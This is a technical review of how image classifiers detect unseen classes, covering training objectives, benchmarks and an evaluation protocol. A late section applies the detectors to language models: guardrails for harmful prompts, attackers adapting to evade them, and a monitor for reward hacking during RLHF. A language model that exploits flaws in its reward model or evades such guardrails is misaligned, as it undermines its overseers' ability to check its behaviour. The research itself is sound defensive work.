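Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so predicting the true probabilities minimises its expected value. With infinite training data, a classifier that minimises it is therefore perfectly calibrated. Vaze and colleagues assume that classifiers with a lower test error are closer to this ideal, so low confidence from these classifiers should be a more reliable sign of an unseen class.

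Good calibration does not imply good detection of unseen classes, because calibration is defined only for images of known classes. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of known-class images correctly and assigns 90% confidence to every image, known or unseen. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 for separating known classes from unseen ones.

Calibration can also improve with almost no effect on detection. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) applied temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number chosen using held-out images from the known classes, to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 2.2 to 1.5 percentage points, while average AUROC went from 0.867 to 0.868.

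A simpler explanation is that more accurate classifiers misclassify fewer known images, and misclassified images are harder to distinguish from unseen ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports that the maximum softmax probability separated unseen images from correctly classified known images with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified ones with an AUROC of only 0.677. The overall AUROC is the average of these two values, weighted by accuracy. If both stay fixed, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% lifts the overall AUROC from 0.815 to 0.861, even though the network has learned nothing more about unseen classes.

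This can't be the whole explanation, since both values changed with accuracy in much the same way across the networks tested. Misclassification also matters much less for some other detectors. Nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.891 against correctly classified images and 0.840 against misclassified ones. GRAM, which uses correlations between features at many layers, scored 0.897 against both.

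### Fifty-six ways to train a ResNet-50

Krumpl and colleagues collected 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet that differed only in how they were trained, and tested 21 detectors on eight unseen datasets. Average AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, it fell slightly as accuracy increased (−0.08). Across all the networks, the rank correlation was 0.04.

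Most of the less accurate networks had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small input changes designed to fool it, so the rising part of the curve mainly shows that strong adversarial training hurts both accuracy and detection. Other differences in training also matter, as five of the 56 networks illustrate. AUROC is the average over all detectors and unseen datasets.

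| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 3.5% | 0.889 |
| AugMix: combines altered copies of one image | 77.6% | 1.9% | 0.897 |
| MixUp: blends two images and their labels | 77.6% | 20.4% | 0.841 |
| CutMix: pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels | 78.6% | 18.8% | 0.797 |
| Noise added to the images | 67.3% | 1.8% | 0.842 |

Neither accuracy nor calibration explains the differences in AUROC. AugMix and MixUp gave the same accuracy, but their AUROC differed by 0.056. The network trained with noise had less than a tenth of MixUp's calibration error and almost the same AUROC. This is an imperfect test of the calibration argument, because the argument concerns only detectors based on confidence, and the AUROC is averaged over detectors of every kind.

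Krumpl and colleagues found that MixUp and CutMix compress the representation and narrow the range of maximum logits, so known and unseen images overlap more. Performance fell most for detectors that depend on particular activation patterns. ReAct and SCALE, for example, did best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50 but much worse on some of the other networks. GRAM's AUROC fell by less than 0.02 on average. The combination of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. A detector tested on only one network may therefore score well only because it happens to suit that network.

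The link between accuracy on known classes and detection of unseen ones also depends on the task. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that the link appears to hold for classifiers that compare images with text, but finds no clear link for models that locate objects within an image. Among these models, ViLD was the best at finding known objects and the worst at flagging unseen ones.

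Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 detection scores to find out which suit which networks. They trained VGG-13 networks and fine-tuned vision transformers on four datasets, using three training methods that each estimate confidence differently. When testing detection, they excluded known images that the network had misclassified, which removed the advantage that accurate networks get from making fewer mistakes.

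For VGG-13, the maximum logit and energy did best on near novelty, while scores based on angles and distances to class boundaries did better on far novelty. For the vision transformers, the best scores tended to measure the part of the representation that a small set of main directions doesn't capture. These rankings correlated with how far each network had progressed towards neural collapse, the tight and even arrangement of known classes. The correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.70, depending on the architecture and training method. It remained between 0.32 and 0.59 after the researchers accounted for performance on known classes, so accuracy alone does not determine which detector to use.

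They then used eight measurements of collapse to predict a shortlist of detectors for a new network. A model fitted to VGG-13 networks worked well on ResNet-18s, reducing the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80% compared with always using the best single detector. But each shortlist contained about eight detectors, and the shortfall was calculated from the best of them, which a designer could not identify without unseen images. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

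### When pretraining includes the unseen classes

A network's pretraining data may contain the classes that a test treats as unseen, as Li and colleagues noted of ImageNet-OOD. In the ImageNet experiment by Vaze and colleagues, the vision transformer detected unseen classes better than expected from its accuracy. But it was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of both sets of unseen classes, so it had already learned from labelled examples of them. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 known classes replaces the final layer but may not erase the features that distinguished the other classes. The result therefore can't show that transformers are better at detecting classes they have never encountered.

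Ordinary ImageNet pretraining causes the same problem when the known and unseen classes are types of bird, car or aircraft, because ImageNet contains some of those classes. Vaze and colleagues avoided it by pretraining without labels on photographs of places. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge could not obtain the resulting weights for *SpHOR* (2025), so they reported results both with ImageNet pretraining and with random starting weights.

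For an ordinary classifier of 100 bird species, pretraining raised the maximum logit's AUROC on the hard unseen species from 0.618 to 0.740, but it also raised accuracy from 53.2% to 85.2%. A network learns a lot about photographs in general from pretraining, so this comparison can't isolate how much of the AUROC improvement came from seeing the test species during pretraining.

The effect of pretraining may depend on how finely the pretraining labels divide the subject. ImageNet distinguishes dozens of bird species but only a few broad kinds of aircraft. With Bahavan and colleagues' own training method, pretraining raised AUROC on hard unseen birds from 0.775 to 0.833, but AUROC on hard unseen aircraft barely changed, from 0.815 to 0.811.

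Broad pretraining is still sensible for a working system. But an undescribed species cannot have a label in ImageNet-21K, so a test for an insect survey should exclude the species it treats as unseen from the pretraining data as well as the classifier's training data.

### Penalising scores one class at a time

Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, which is a weakness if a detector later uses their size. Perera and Patel (2019), in *Deep Transfer Learning for Multiple Class Novelty Detection*, add a membership loss that treats each logit separately. For an image of class y among K known classes, it is

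L_M = [1 − σ(ℓ_y)]² + (λ / (K − 1)) Σ_{k≠y} σ(ℓₖ)²,

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term penalises a low score for the correct class, and the second penalises high scores for the others. Perera and Patel set λ to 5.

Suppose there are two classes and the first is correct. Logits of (5, 2), (−1, −4) and (1.5, −1.5) all have a cross-entropy of 0.049, because the first logit is 3 higher than the second in each pair. Their membership losses are 3.88, 0.54 and 0.20. The first pair is penalized because the wrong class has a high logit, and the second because the correct class has a low one.

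Perera and Patel's other change is a reference dataset of labelled images from outside the problem. Two copies of the network share all their weights except those of the final layer. One copy classifies the reference images and the other the known classes, and training minimises

cross-entropy on reference images + cross-entropy on known images + L_M on known images.

Training with the reference images makes the network learn features that respond to other objects, and these features can count as evidence against every known class. The detector uses only the maximum logit. In one example, an ordinary network trained to recognize calculators gave a picture of playing cards a high calculator score. After the new training, the cards activated additional features and all the known-class scores were low.

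On 128 known classes from Caltech-256, a collection of everyday objects, ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.854. The membership loss alone raised this to 0.865, the reference dataset alone to 0.864, and both together to 0.906. Accuracy on known classes also rose, from 90.8% to 93.9% in the main Caltech-256 experiment, so part of the improvement in detection may come from better classification.

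With the VGG16 network, the method's largest gain over the best alternative was on dog breeds, where AUROC rose from 0.780 to 0.825. But the dog photographs come from ImageNet, which Perera and Patel also used for pretraining and as the reference dataset, so the network had probably learned from labelled examples of the "unseen" breeds. A test on birds gives cleaner evidence about the effect of the reference images. With only dog photographs as the reference, AUROC was 0.945, compared with 0.931 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.958 with ImageNet as the reference. The network could not have learned the unseen bird species from the dog photographs, although it might have learned them from ImageNet during pretraining.

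### Training the length of the vector

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, train a network to give unfamiliar images short vectors. Their objectosphere loss requires sample unknowns, which are training images that belong to none of the known classes. It treats the two kinds of image differently:

- for a known image, cross-entropy + λ · max(ξ − ‖z‖, 0)²;
- for a sample unknown, −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ + λ‖z‖²,

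where pₖ is the probability given to class k. The first rule penalises known images whose vectors are shorter than ξ. The second pulls the vectors of sample unknowns towards the origin and their probabilities towards 1/K for each class. If the logits have no added constants, a vector of zeros achieves both goals at once.

When a network is trained to give sample unknowns short vectors, short vectors for unfamiliar images result from that design, so they are not evidence that ordinary training also produces them. The loss does not guarantee short vectors for classes unlike the samples. Even if Dietterich's group had used leaves, twigs and worms as samples, an undescribed mayfly might still activate the features for known mayflies.

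Haas's method scales feature vectors to length 1 during training and needs no examples of unknown classes. Because of this scaling, doubling a vector's original length doesn't change the loss, so training doesn't directly encourage longer vectors for easy images. Unfamiliar images still produced shorter vectors at test time. This is evidence against the idea that vectors differ in length only because ordinary cross-entropy rewards long vectors for confident answers.

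### Spherical and contrastive objectives

Bahavan and colleagues separate learning the representation from learning to classify. In the first stage of their method, SpHOR, a temporary layer converts each representation into a new vector v of length 1. Each class also has a direction μₖ of length 1, which the network learns. The probability of class k is

Pₖ = exp(v · μₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(v · μⱼ / τ),

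where τ is a temperature, and the loss is −Σₖ Sₖ log Pₖ, where Sₖ is the share of class k in the image's label. An ordinary image belongs almost entirely to one class. A Mixup blend may be half one class and half another, so the loss pulls it to a point between their directions. Bahavan and colleagues intend these blends to imitate unseen classes that resemble known ones. A further term,

R = log [average over pairs i ≠ j of exp((μᵢ · μⱼ)² / τ)],

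is smallest when all the class directions are at right angles.

The second stage discards the temporary layer and the class directions, freezes the rest of the network, and trains an ordinary linear classifier on the unscaled representations. The table compares this method with two alternatives. All three start from random weights and use the maximum logit as the detector. Supervised contrastive training compares images with one another instead of with class directions.

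| Known classes | Training | Accuracy | AUROC, easy unseen classes | AUROC, hard unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Cross-entropy with Mixup | 56.9% | 0.702 | 0.637 |
| Birds | Supervised contrastive | 77.8% | 0.879 | 0.771 |
| Birds | SpHOR | 82.7% | 0.875 | 0.775 |
| Cars | Cross-entropy with Mixup | 86.9% | 0.874 | 0.778 |
| Cars | Supervised contrastive | 78.7% | 0.752 | 0.657 |
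| Cars | SpHOR | 94.4% | 0.930 | 0.811 |
| Aircraft | Cross-entropy with Mixup | 82.1% | 0.844 | 0.784 |
| Aircraft | Supervised contrastive | 66.7% | 0.826 | 0.777 |
| Aircraft | SpHOR | 88.3% | 0.897 | 0.815 |

Within each dataset, the more accurate network almost always has the higher AUROC. The only exception is easy unseen birds, where contrastive training is slightly ahead of SpHOR. The results therefore fit Vaze and colleagues' finding as well as they fit the claim that spherical representations are especially suited to detection. The right-angle term made little consistent difference, raising AUROC on hard unseen birds from 0.752 to 0.775 but lowering it on hard unseen aircraft from 0.826 to 0.815.

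SpHOR seems to make the choice of detector less important. With SpHOR, a combined measure of classification and detection on the easy unseen classes had a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point across four detectors, compared with about 6 for each alternative.

Bahavan and colleagues also measured how well the feature norm alone separates known from unseen classes. The AUROC depended heavily on two choices in the first stage of training.

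| First-stage training | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither Mixup nor label smoothing | 0.713 | 0.842 | 0.711 |
| Mixup | 0.654 | 0.725 | 0.558 |
| Label smoothing | 0.791 | 0.869 | 0.829 |
| Both | 0.787 | 0.904 | 0.850 |

Unseen classes tended to have shorter vectors than known ones in all these networks, but with Mixup alone, the vectors for aircraft were barely shorter. Differences like these may help explain why studies of public ImageNet models disagree about vector length. Mixup still improved detection overall, partly because it made the vectors of unseen images point in directions less like those of known images.

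Mixup helped here, whereas Krumpl and colleagues found that it was harmful on ImageNet. The bird, car and aircraft datasets are much smaller than ImageNet, and Mixup raised accuracy substantially when training started from random weights. For cars, an ordinary classifier's accuracy rose from 76.5% to 86.9%, and its AUROC on easy unseen classes rose from 0.793 to 0.874. On ImageNet, Mixup adds less than two points of accuracy, which may not be enough to offset the compression of the representation.

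### Forcing tighter clusters

Ray found that adding CenterLoss to cross-entropy training lowered average AUROC for detecting unseen classes from 0.948 to 0.937, while accuracy on the known classes rose slightly, from 93.1% to 93.4%. CenterLoss penalises each training vector's squared distance from the centre of its class. Ray expected it to help, since known classes that occupy less space should be easier to separate from an unseen class. The known classes were those of CIFAR-10, and the unseen images were house numbers, 50 classes from CIFAR-100 and random noise. AUROC on the CIFAR-100 classes fell from 0.908 to 0.896.

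Ray suggests that overly tight clusters make it harder to detect images that fall between them, or distort the covariance matrix used by the Mahalanobis distance. But the evidence that CenterLoss hurts detection is weak, because it comes from one training run with CenterLoss and one without. Over five runs with CenterLoss, AUROC averaged 0.934 and varied by about 0.009. The single run without it was 0.015 higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

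The detector was also unusual in using a small network, trained on examples of house numbers and noise, to combine a Mahalanobis distance on features from two layers with two other scores. It could therefore adjust to two of the three kinds of novelty in the test, although the test used different house-number images. The result might not carry over to a detector fitted only to known classes.

Other evidence suggests that neural collapse helps detection. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, Harun and colleagues controlled the degree of collapse during training and found that more collapse improved detection but made the network worse at handling familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions. Ray cites Haas and colleagues as showing that scaling vectors during training makes collapse happen earlier and improves detection.

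These findings are compatible with Ray's, even if the harm from CenterLoss is real. Neural collapse involves evenly spaced class means as well as tight clusters, whereas CenterLoss penalises only the spread within each class, so its penalty does not push the classes apart.

Tightening also helps only if it affects known images more than unseen ones. Suppose the images of a known class have a standard deviation of 1, and an unseen image lies 3 units from their mean. If training halves every distance from the mean, the standard deviation becomes 0.5 and the unseen image lies 1.5 units away, which is still three standard deviations out. If the unseen image stays where it was, it is now six standard deviations out and much easier to detect. But if the unseen image shares the features that training uses to gather the class together, it may end up less than three standard deviations out. The dogs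 that landed among the cats in Li and colleagues' experiment are an extreme example.

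## How well does detection carry over to other data and other kinds of novelty?

A detector that works well on one set of unseen classes can fail on another. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no detector can be guaranteed to beat chance without assumptions about the novelty it will face, even if its designer knows the exact distribution of known inputs.

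The proof relies on the fact that a detector reduces each input to one number.

1. Let P be the distribution of known inputs. Under almost any score, many different inputs get the same value.
2. Build a new distribution Q that produces each value as often as P does, but change which of the inputs with that value occur.
3. Q differs from P, yet its scores have exactly the same distribution.
4. Every threshold therefore rejects the same share of new inputs as of known ones, and the AUROC is 0.5.

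For example, suppose known inputs form a round Gaussian cloud around the origin and the score is their probability density, which depends only on distance from the origin. Moving every point onto one diagonal line without changing its distance from the origin leaves all the scores the same, even though a line looks nothing like a round cloud.

The theorem means that a claim about detection is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of novelty. If p(x) is the density of the known inputs and q(x) that of the new ones, the best possible score is the ratio p(x)/q(x), which changes whenever q does. Every detector fails for some Q, but the theorem does not imply that any single Q makes them all fail, and many of the failures involve inputs that nobody would ever photograph.

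A more accurate model of the known data can be a worse detector. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath treated one image generator as the true source of known images and partly trained a second generator on 40,000 of its samples. The second generator separated these samples from photographs of celebrities with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the first. Li and colleagues also found this effect with Gaussians.

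### How the benchmarks are built

A detector's test results depend on which unseen images researchers choose. When those images come from a separate dataset, a detector can succeed by responding to a different style of photograph. Vaze and colleagues designed the Semantic Shift Benchmark to avoid this. For ImageNet, it takes the unseen classes from ImageNet-21K and sorts them into easy and hard sets by their distance from the known classes in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree. For birds, it divides one dataset into known and unseen species and uses their visible attributes to determine which unseen ones are hard.

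Classes with different names can still overlap. *In or Out?* inspected 400 random images from each of 12 test sets for ImageNet and found known objects in 41.6% of those from SSB-hard, the benchmark's hard ImageNet set, and 53.4% of those from the easy set. The share was 59.5% for a popular set of places, but only 2.5% for a set of iNaturalist plants. Some supposedly unseen classes belong to a known one, as rainbow lorikeets belong to "lorikeet". In other cases, a known object happens to be in the picture, such as a plate next to a table knife.

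These hidden known images limit the score that even a perfect detector can achieve. If they score like any other known images, the highest possible AUROC on SSB-hard is

0.584 × 1 + 0.416 × 0.5 = 0.79,

and the lowest possible FPR95 is about 40%. They can also make a better classifier look worse. In one photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognised the oranges in the background and was confident, which counted as an error. A ResNet-50 made an unconfident guess of "squirrel monkey", which counted as a success.

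*In or Out?* built NINCO to fix this by checking every image by hand and removing any in which a known object was even partly visible or the content was unclear. This left 5,879 images in 64 classes, more than half of which are species. But the images come from several sources other than ImageNet, so they may still differ from it in style.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to remove both problems. They started with ImageNet-21K and excluded the known classes along with all broader and narrower terms for them. They also excluded everything under "organism" in WordNet, because WordNet's categories for living things overlap in ways that its hierarchy does not record. For example, "herbivore" includes images of cattle but is not listed as a broader term for cattle. After manual checks, 637 classes and 31,807 images remained.

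One test suggests that ImageNet-OOD contains few cues from style. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky ran detectors on ResNet-50s with random weights, which had not learned any classes. The detectors still tended to flag blurred ImageNet photographs as novel and accept noisy ones as known, but they did no better than chance on ImageNet-OOD. This cleaner design excludes animals and plants, so the benchmark can't show how well a detector would find a new species.

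Many papers chose their own datasets, and some tuned their detectors on the test images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark with a fixed set of datasets and separate images for tuning. When CIFAR-10 is the known data, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet serve as near novelty, and images of digits, house numbers, textures and places serve as far novelty. The benchmark excludes 1,203 TinyImageNet images that overlap with the CIFAR classes and reserves 20 other TinyImageNet classes for tuning.

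The ImageNet benchmark has SSB-hard and NINCO in the near group and iNaturalist, textures and OpenImage-O in the far group. These groups were chosen partly by how well existing detectors did on each dataset, because similarity is hard to define with a thousand varied known classes. The finding that near novelty is harder on ImageNet is therefore partly a result of how the groups were chosen.

### Results for near and far novelty

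The table gives AUROC from OpenOOD v1.5 for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Maximum logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
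| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

The ranking of these scores changes almost completely between the two datasets. ASH is the worst on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. On ImageNet, nearest neighbours and ViM are better than the softmax probability at detecting far novelty but worse at detecting near novelty, so an average over both kinds would hide the difference.

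The near-novelty results for ImageNet look worse than they should because they include SSB-hard. By the calculation above, even a perfect detector would average only about 0.90 over SSB-hard and NINCO. Better training improves the results. For example, ASH reached 0.822 on near novelty with AugMix. These figures date from 2023 and 2024. Newer combinations of network and detector do much better on NINCO, where Mahalanobis++ has reached an FPR95 of 18.4%.

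Averages also hide severe failures on individual classes. The best detector on NINCO in *In or Out?* combined the Mahalanobis distance with a pretrained vision transformer. It accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, 91% of cat-faced spiders and 84% of doughnuts as known classes. The classifier often labelled the seals as sea lions. The seal photographs contain enough detail to identify the animals, since a transformer trained to recognise all the ImageNet-21K classes labelled 92% of them correctly.

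### New classes or new styles?

Newer detectors do much better than the softmax probability on some datasets, but this advantage nearly disappears when only the class is new. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. On OpenImage-O, AUROC was 0.846 for the softmax probability, 0.889 for ViM and 0.901 for a version of ASH. On ImageNet-OOD, where only the class is new, the AUROCs for these three were 0.798, 0.798 and 0.795, and the best of the nine scores reached only 0.807.

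The newer scores respond more strongly to a change of style. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared sketches of known classes with ordinary photographs of unseen ones. ViM had an AUROC of 0.318, so it rated the sketch as more novel in about two-thirds of sketch-photograph pairs. The softmax probability scored 0.464, still slightly worse than guessing. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich lowered the classifier's confidence only from about 100% to 98%, but the share of unseen images that ViM rated as less familiar than the photograph fell from 99% to 61.6%.

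A detector that succeeds on a separate dataset may rely on different evidence than it needs to detect a new class. Wang, Vaze and Han measured the strongest activation in each block of a ResNet-18 trained on four CIFAR-10 classes. Images of the other CIFAR-10 classes produced activations similar to those of known images in the early blocks and differed only in later ones. Images of house numbers, from a separate dataset, already differed in the early blocks, where networks respond to edges and textures, but were more similar to known images in later blocks.

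Changes of style also make detectors less useful, because a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog and should not count as a new class. Zhang, Yang and colleagues added corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and newly collected images of known classes to the known test set. On near novelty for ImageNet, AUROC fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods, and from 0.760 to 0.608 for the softmax probability.

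Whether a detector should reject an unfamiliar picture of a known class depends on its purpose. If the classifier would mislabel the picture, rejecting it prevents an error. Some researchers therefore prefer to measure failure detection, in which the detector should accept only the images that the classifier labels correctly. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky evaluated the scores this way on ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD, the softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.869 and the maximum logit 0.841.

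The maximum logit detected new classes slightly better than the softmax probability did, with 0.805 against 0.798. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that the two ranked the unseen images almost identically. The maximum logit gained its small lead by giving higher scores to known images that the classifier had mislabelled. This helps if the goal is to find new classes, but it makes the detector worse at preventing mistakes.

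### Methods that stop working at scale

Outlier Exposure trains a network to give every known class equal probability on auxiliary images from outside those classes. Wang, Vaze and Han found it the best method on the standard small benchmarks. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and the maximum logit as the score, it raised average AUROC on six other datasets from 0.944 to 0.986. On four tests with new classes, the average rose from 0.903 to 0.936.

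It did worse on larger problems. The table shows average AUROC for a ResNet-50, again using the maximum logit. The new classes come from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, and the new styles are corrupted images and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes.

| Training | New classes | New styles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.841 | 0.773 |
| Outlier Exposure with images of places | 0.808 | 0.712 |
| Outlier Exposure with varied web photographs | 0.711 | 0.731 |

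Most of the drop in AUROC came from birds, cars and aircraft. With images of places, AUROC on the hard ImageNet classes stayed about the same, at 0.756 compared with 0.751.

Wang, Vaze and Han attribute the difference to how closely the auxiliary images resemble the test images. On the small benchmarks, the nearest neighbours of unseen test images were often auxiliary images, so the network had already been trained on similar images. This was less consistent on the large benchmarks, and detection became less accurate as the distance between auxiliary and test images grew. In OpenOOD v1.5, Outlier Exposure also had the highest AUROC for near novelty on CIFAR-100, where the auxiliary classes resembled one of the test sets but did not overlap with it. For an insect survey, images of other aquatic insects should therefore be more useful than random photographs, just as auxiliary moth images helped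 Tan and colleagues detect unseen moths.

Wang, Vaze and Han also conclude that scores sensitive to vector length, particularly the maximum logit and energy, are the most reliable across small and large benchmarks. Their results support this more strongly for new styles than for new classes. On a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, the maximum logit averaged an AUROC of 0.779 for new styles, compared with 0.755 for the softmax probability. For new classes, both averaged 0.807. On the large benchmarks, length-sensitive scores therefore match the softmax probability at detecting new classes, but lose the small advantage they had on the small benchmarks.

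A score can be sensitive to length and still be unreliable. GradNorm, which Wang, Vaze and Han also describe as length-sensitive, measures how strongly the network's weights would change if training pushed an image's probabilities towards equality. In OpenOOD v1.5, its AUROC was 0.903 on far novelty for ImageNet but only 0.549 on near novelty for CIFAR-10. Performance also depends on how the classifier is trained. When Wang, Vaze and Han added Mixup, the maximum logit's average AUROC on the six datasets paired with CIFAR-10 fell from 0.944 to 0.866, slightly below the softmax probability's 0.878.

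### How closely related is the unseen species?

In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) used biological classification as a scale of similarity. They divided iNat2021, a collection of photographs of 10,000 species, into seven levels of novelty. They trained one set of networks on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species. At the nearest level, an unseen species shares a genus with a known one, and at the next it shares only a family. The farthest level for both groups consists of species from other kingdoms, such as plants.

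The nearest level includes 297 birds and 505 insects, far more than most tests of closely related classes. Lang and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch, so none could have learned about the unseen species from ImageNet.

They compared three kinds of score:

- familiarity scores, which use the maximum logit or softmax probability;
- disagreement scores, which measure how much the predictions of several networks differ;
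- the distance to the nearest training vector, after scaling every vector to length 1.

The best kind of score depended on how closely the unseen species was related to the known ones, and familiarity scores did best on the closest relatives. This agrees with the ImageNet results above, where nearest neighbours fell behind the softmax probability only on near novelty. Close relatives can still be hard to detect. Lang and colleagues describe a "familiarity trap", in which a network confidently assigns a new species to a similar known one because the two share so many features.

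Detection also depends on how specific the training labels are. Networks trained to name species detected novelty better than networks trained on broader groups, even when the unseen organisms were very distant. Dietterich and Guyer's result with extra CIFAR-100 classes is consistent with this.

One might expect that teaching a network the biological hierarchy would help as well. Lang and colleagues trained it to predict the genus, family and higher groups along with the species. This could improve detection of distant organisms, but it made little difference for close relatives. They then tried the reverse, minimising

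L₀ − λ(L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T),

where L₀ is the cross-entropy for species and the other terms are the cross-entropies for successively broader groups. Small classifiers attached to the network try to predict these groups, while the network learns features that make the groups hard to predict. The aim is to make it rely on features specific to each species, so that a new relative looks less familiar. AUROC for close relatives improved by up to 2% in relative terms, which would raise 0.80 to about 0.816.

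*Learning State-Based Node Representations from a Class Hierarchy* still sees the hierarchy as useful for near novelty. It argues that a model can use the relationships among known classes to pick up fine distinctions, which should help it notice a new class that shares a parent with known ones. Both positions could be right if the benefit depends on how the network uses the hierarchy, since Lang and colleagues tested only simple ways of adding it to training.

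### Applying the recipe to text

Language models also turn their inputs into vectors, so the same detectors can flag unusual text. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) tested this as a way for an assistant to reject strange or harmful requests without relying on previously collected harmful examples. It fitted a detector to the model's activations on ordinary requests for help and measured how far the activations for harmful requests lay from them.

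The researchers started with the Mahalanobis distance from a single mean. The relative Mahalanobis distance would not work unchanged because it needs separate classes, and ordinary requests don't divide naturally into meaningful ones. With only one class, the class mean and covariance are the same as those of the whole training set, so subtracting one distance from the other always gives zero. The researchers therefore developed a simplified version of the relative distance.

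A high score means that a request is unlike the ordinary ones, not that it is harmful. A harmless request for a poem in an invented language might score high, and the detector might miss a harmful question in everyday wording.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) follows the method used for images more closely. It starts with a guardrail, a model trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. *AdaptiveGuard* represents each prompt as the average of the second-to-last layer's vectors for the prompt's words and word fragments. It then applies the class-wise Mahalanobis method, with safe and unsafe prompts as the two known classes, and flags any prompt too far from both.

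A new kind of attack on a language model is usually an unsafe prompt in an unfamiliar form, so it belongs to a known class. Sensitivity to style, a drawback when searching for new species, could therefore be an advantage here. But separating safe from unsafe prompts requires only one bit of information, so training does little to make the guardrail preserve other differences between prompts. Attackers can also adapt, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues note that deliberately altered inputs can easily defeat existing detectors.

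A third application is monitoring the training of language models. Developers often train a model to produce responses that score highly under a reward model, which predicts how much people would like each response. The model may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of giving better answers, a problem called reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how far each response is from the responses the model gave before this training, using the Mahalanobis distance in the reward model's internal representation. It compares these distances across 15 datasets and three language models, with GPT-4 judging which responses show reward hacking. A response could also be far from the earlier ones because training had improved it.

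### An evaluation protocol

These results suggest how to test a detector before relying on it.

1. **Hold out several different sets of classes.** Retrain the network for each split, and keep the held-out classes out of any pretraining data. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, averages its handwritten-digit test over five splits of six known and four unseen digits. The number of unseen classes matters more than the number of images. If FPR95 has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across classes, an average over four randomly chosen classes has a standard error of 15 points, even with thousands of images of each.
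2. **Look at the unseen images.** Class names alone do not reveal a known object in the background, and a random sample of 400 images is enough to show whether the problem is serious.
3. **Report near and far novelty separately.** Define the groups before testing, for example by shared genus or family. Publish the results for each class as well, so that a failure on one type of seal does not disappear into an average.
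4. **Test known classes under new conditions.** Include different cameras, lighting and seasons, and report how many of these images the detector rejects. Add a few blank images too. In *In or Out?*, ViM accepted every completely black image on one pretrained network, and a faulty camera could easily produce one.
5. **Tune on other novelties.** Choose the layer, the score and its settings using unseen classes that do not appear in the final test. These should also differ in kind from the test classes, since auxiliary images can give an unfair advantage just by resembling them.
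6. **Include the softmax probability as a baseline.** Report results for correctly classified and misclassified known images separately, because a detector can gain on one group without getting better at recognising new classes.

For the 54 stream insect taxa, a designer could train five networks, leaving a different fifth of the taxa out of each. The designer could use about half of each network's left-out taxa for tuning and the rest for testing. The designer would report separate results for test taxa that share a family with a known taxon and those that don't, and would treat leaves and twigs as far novelty.
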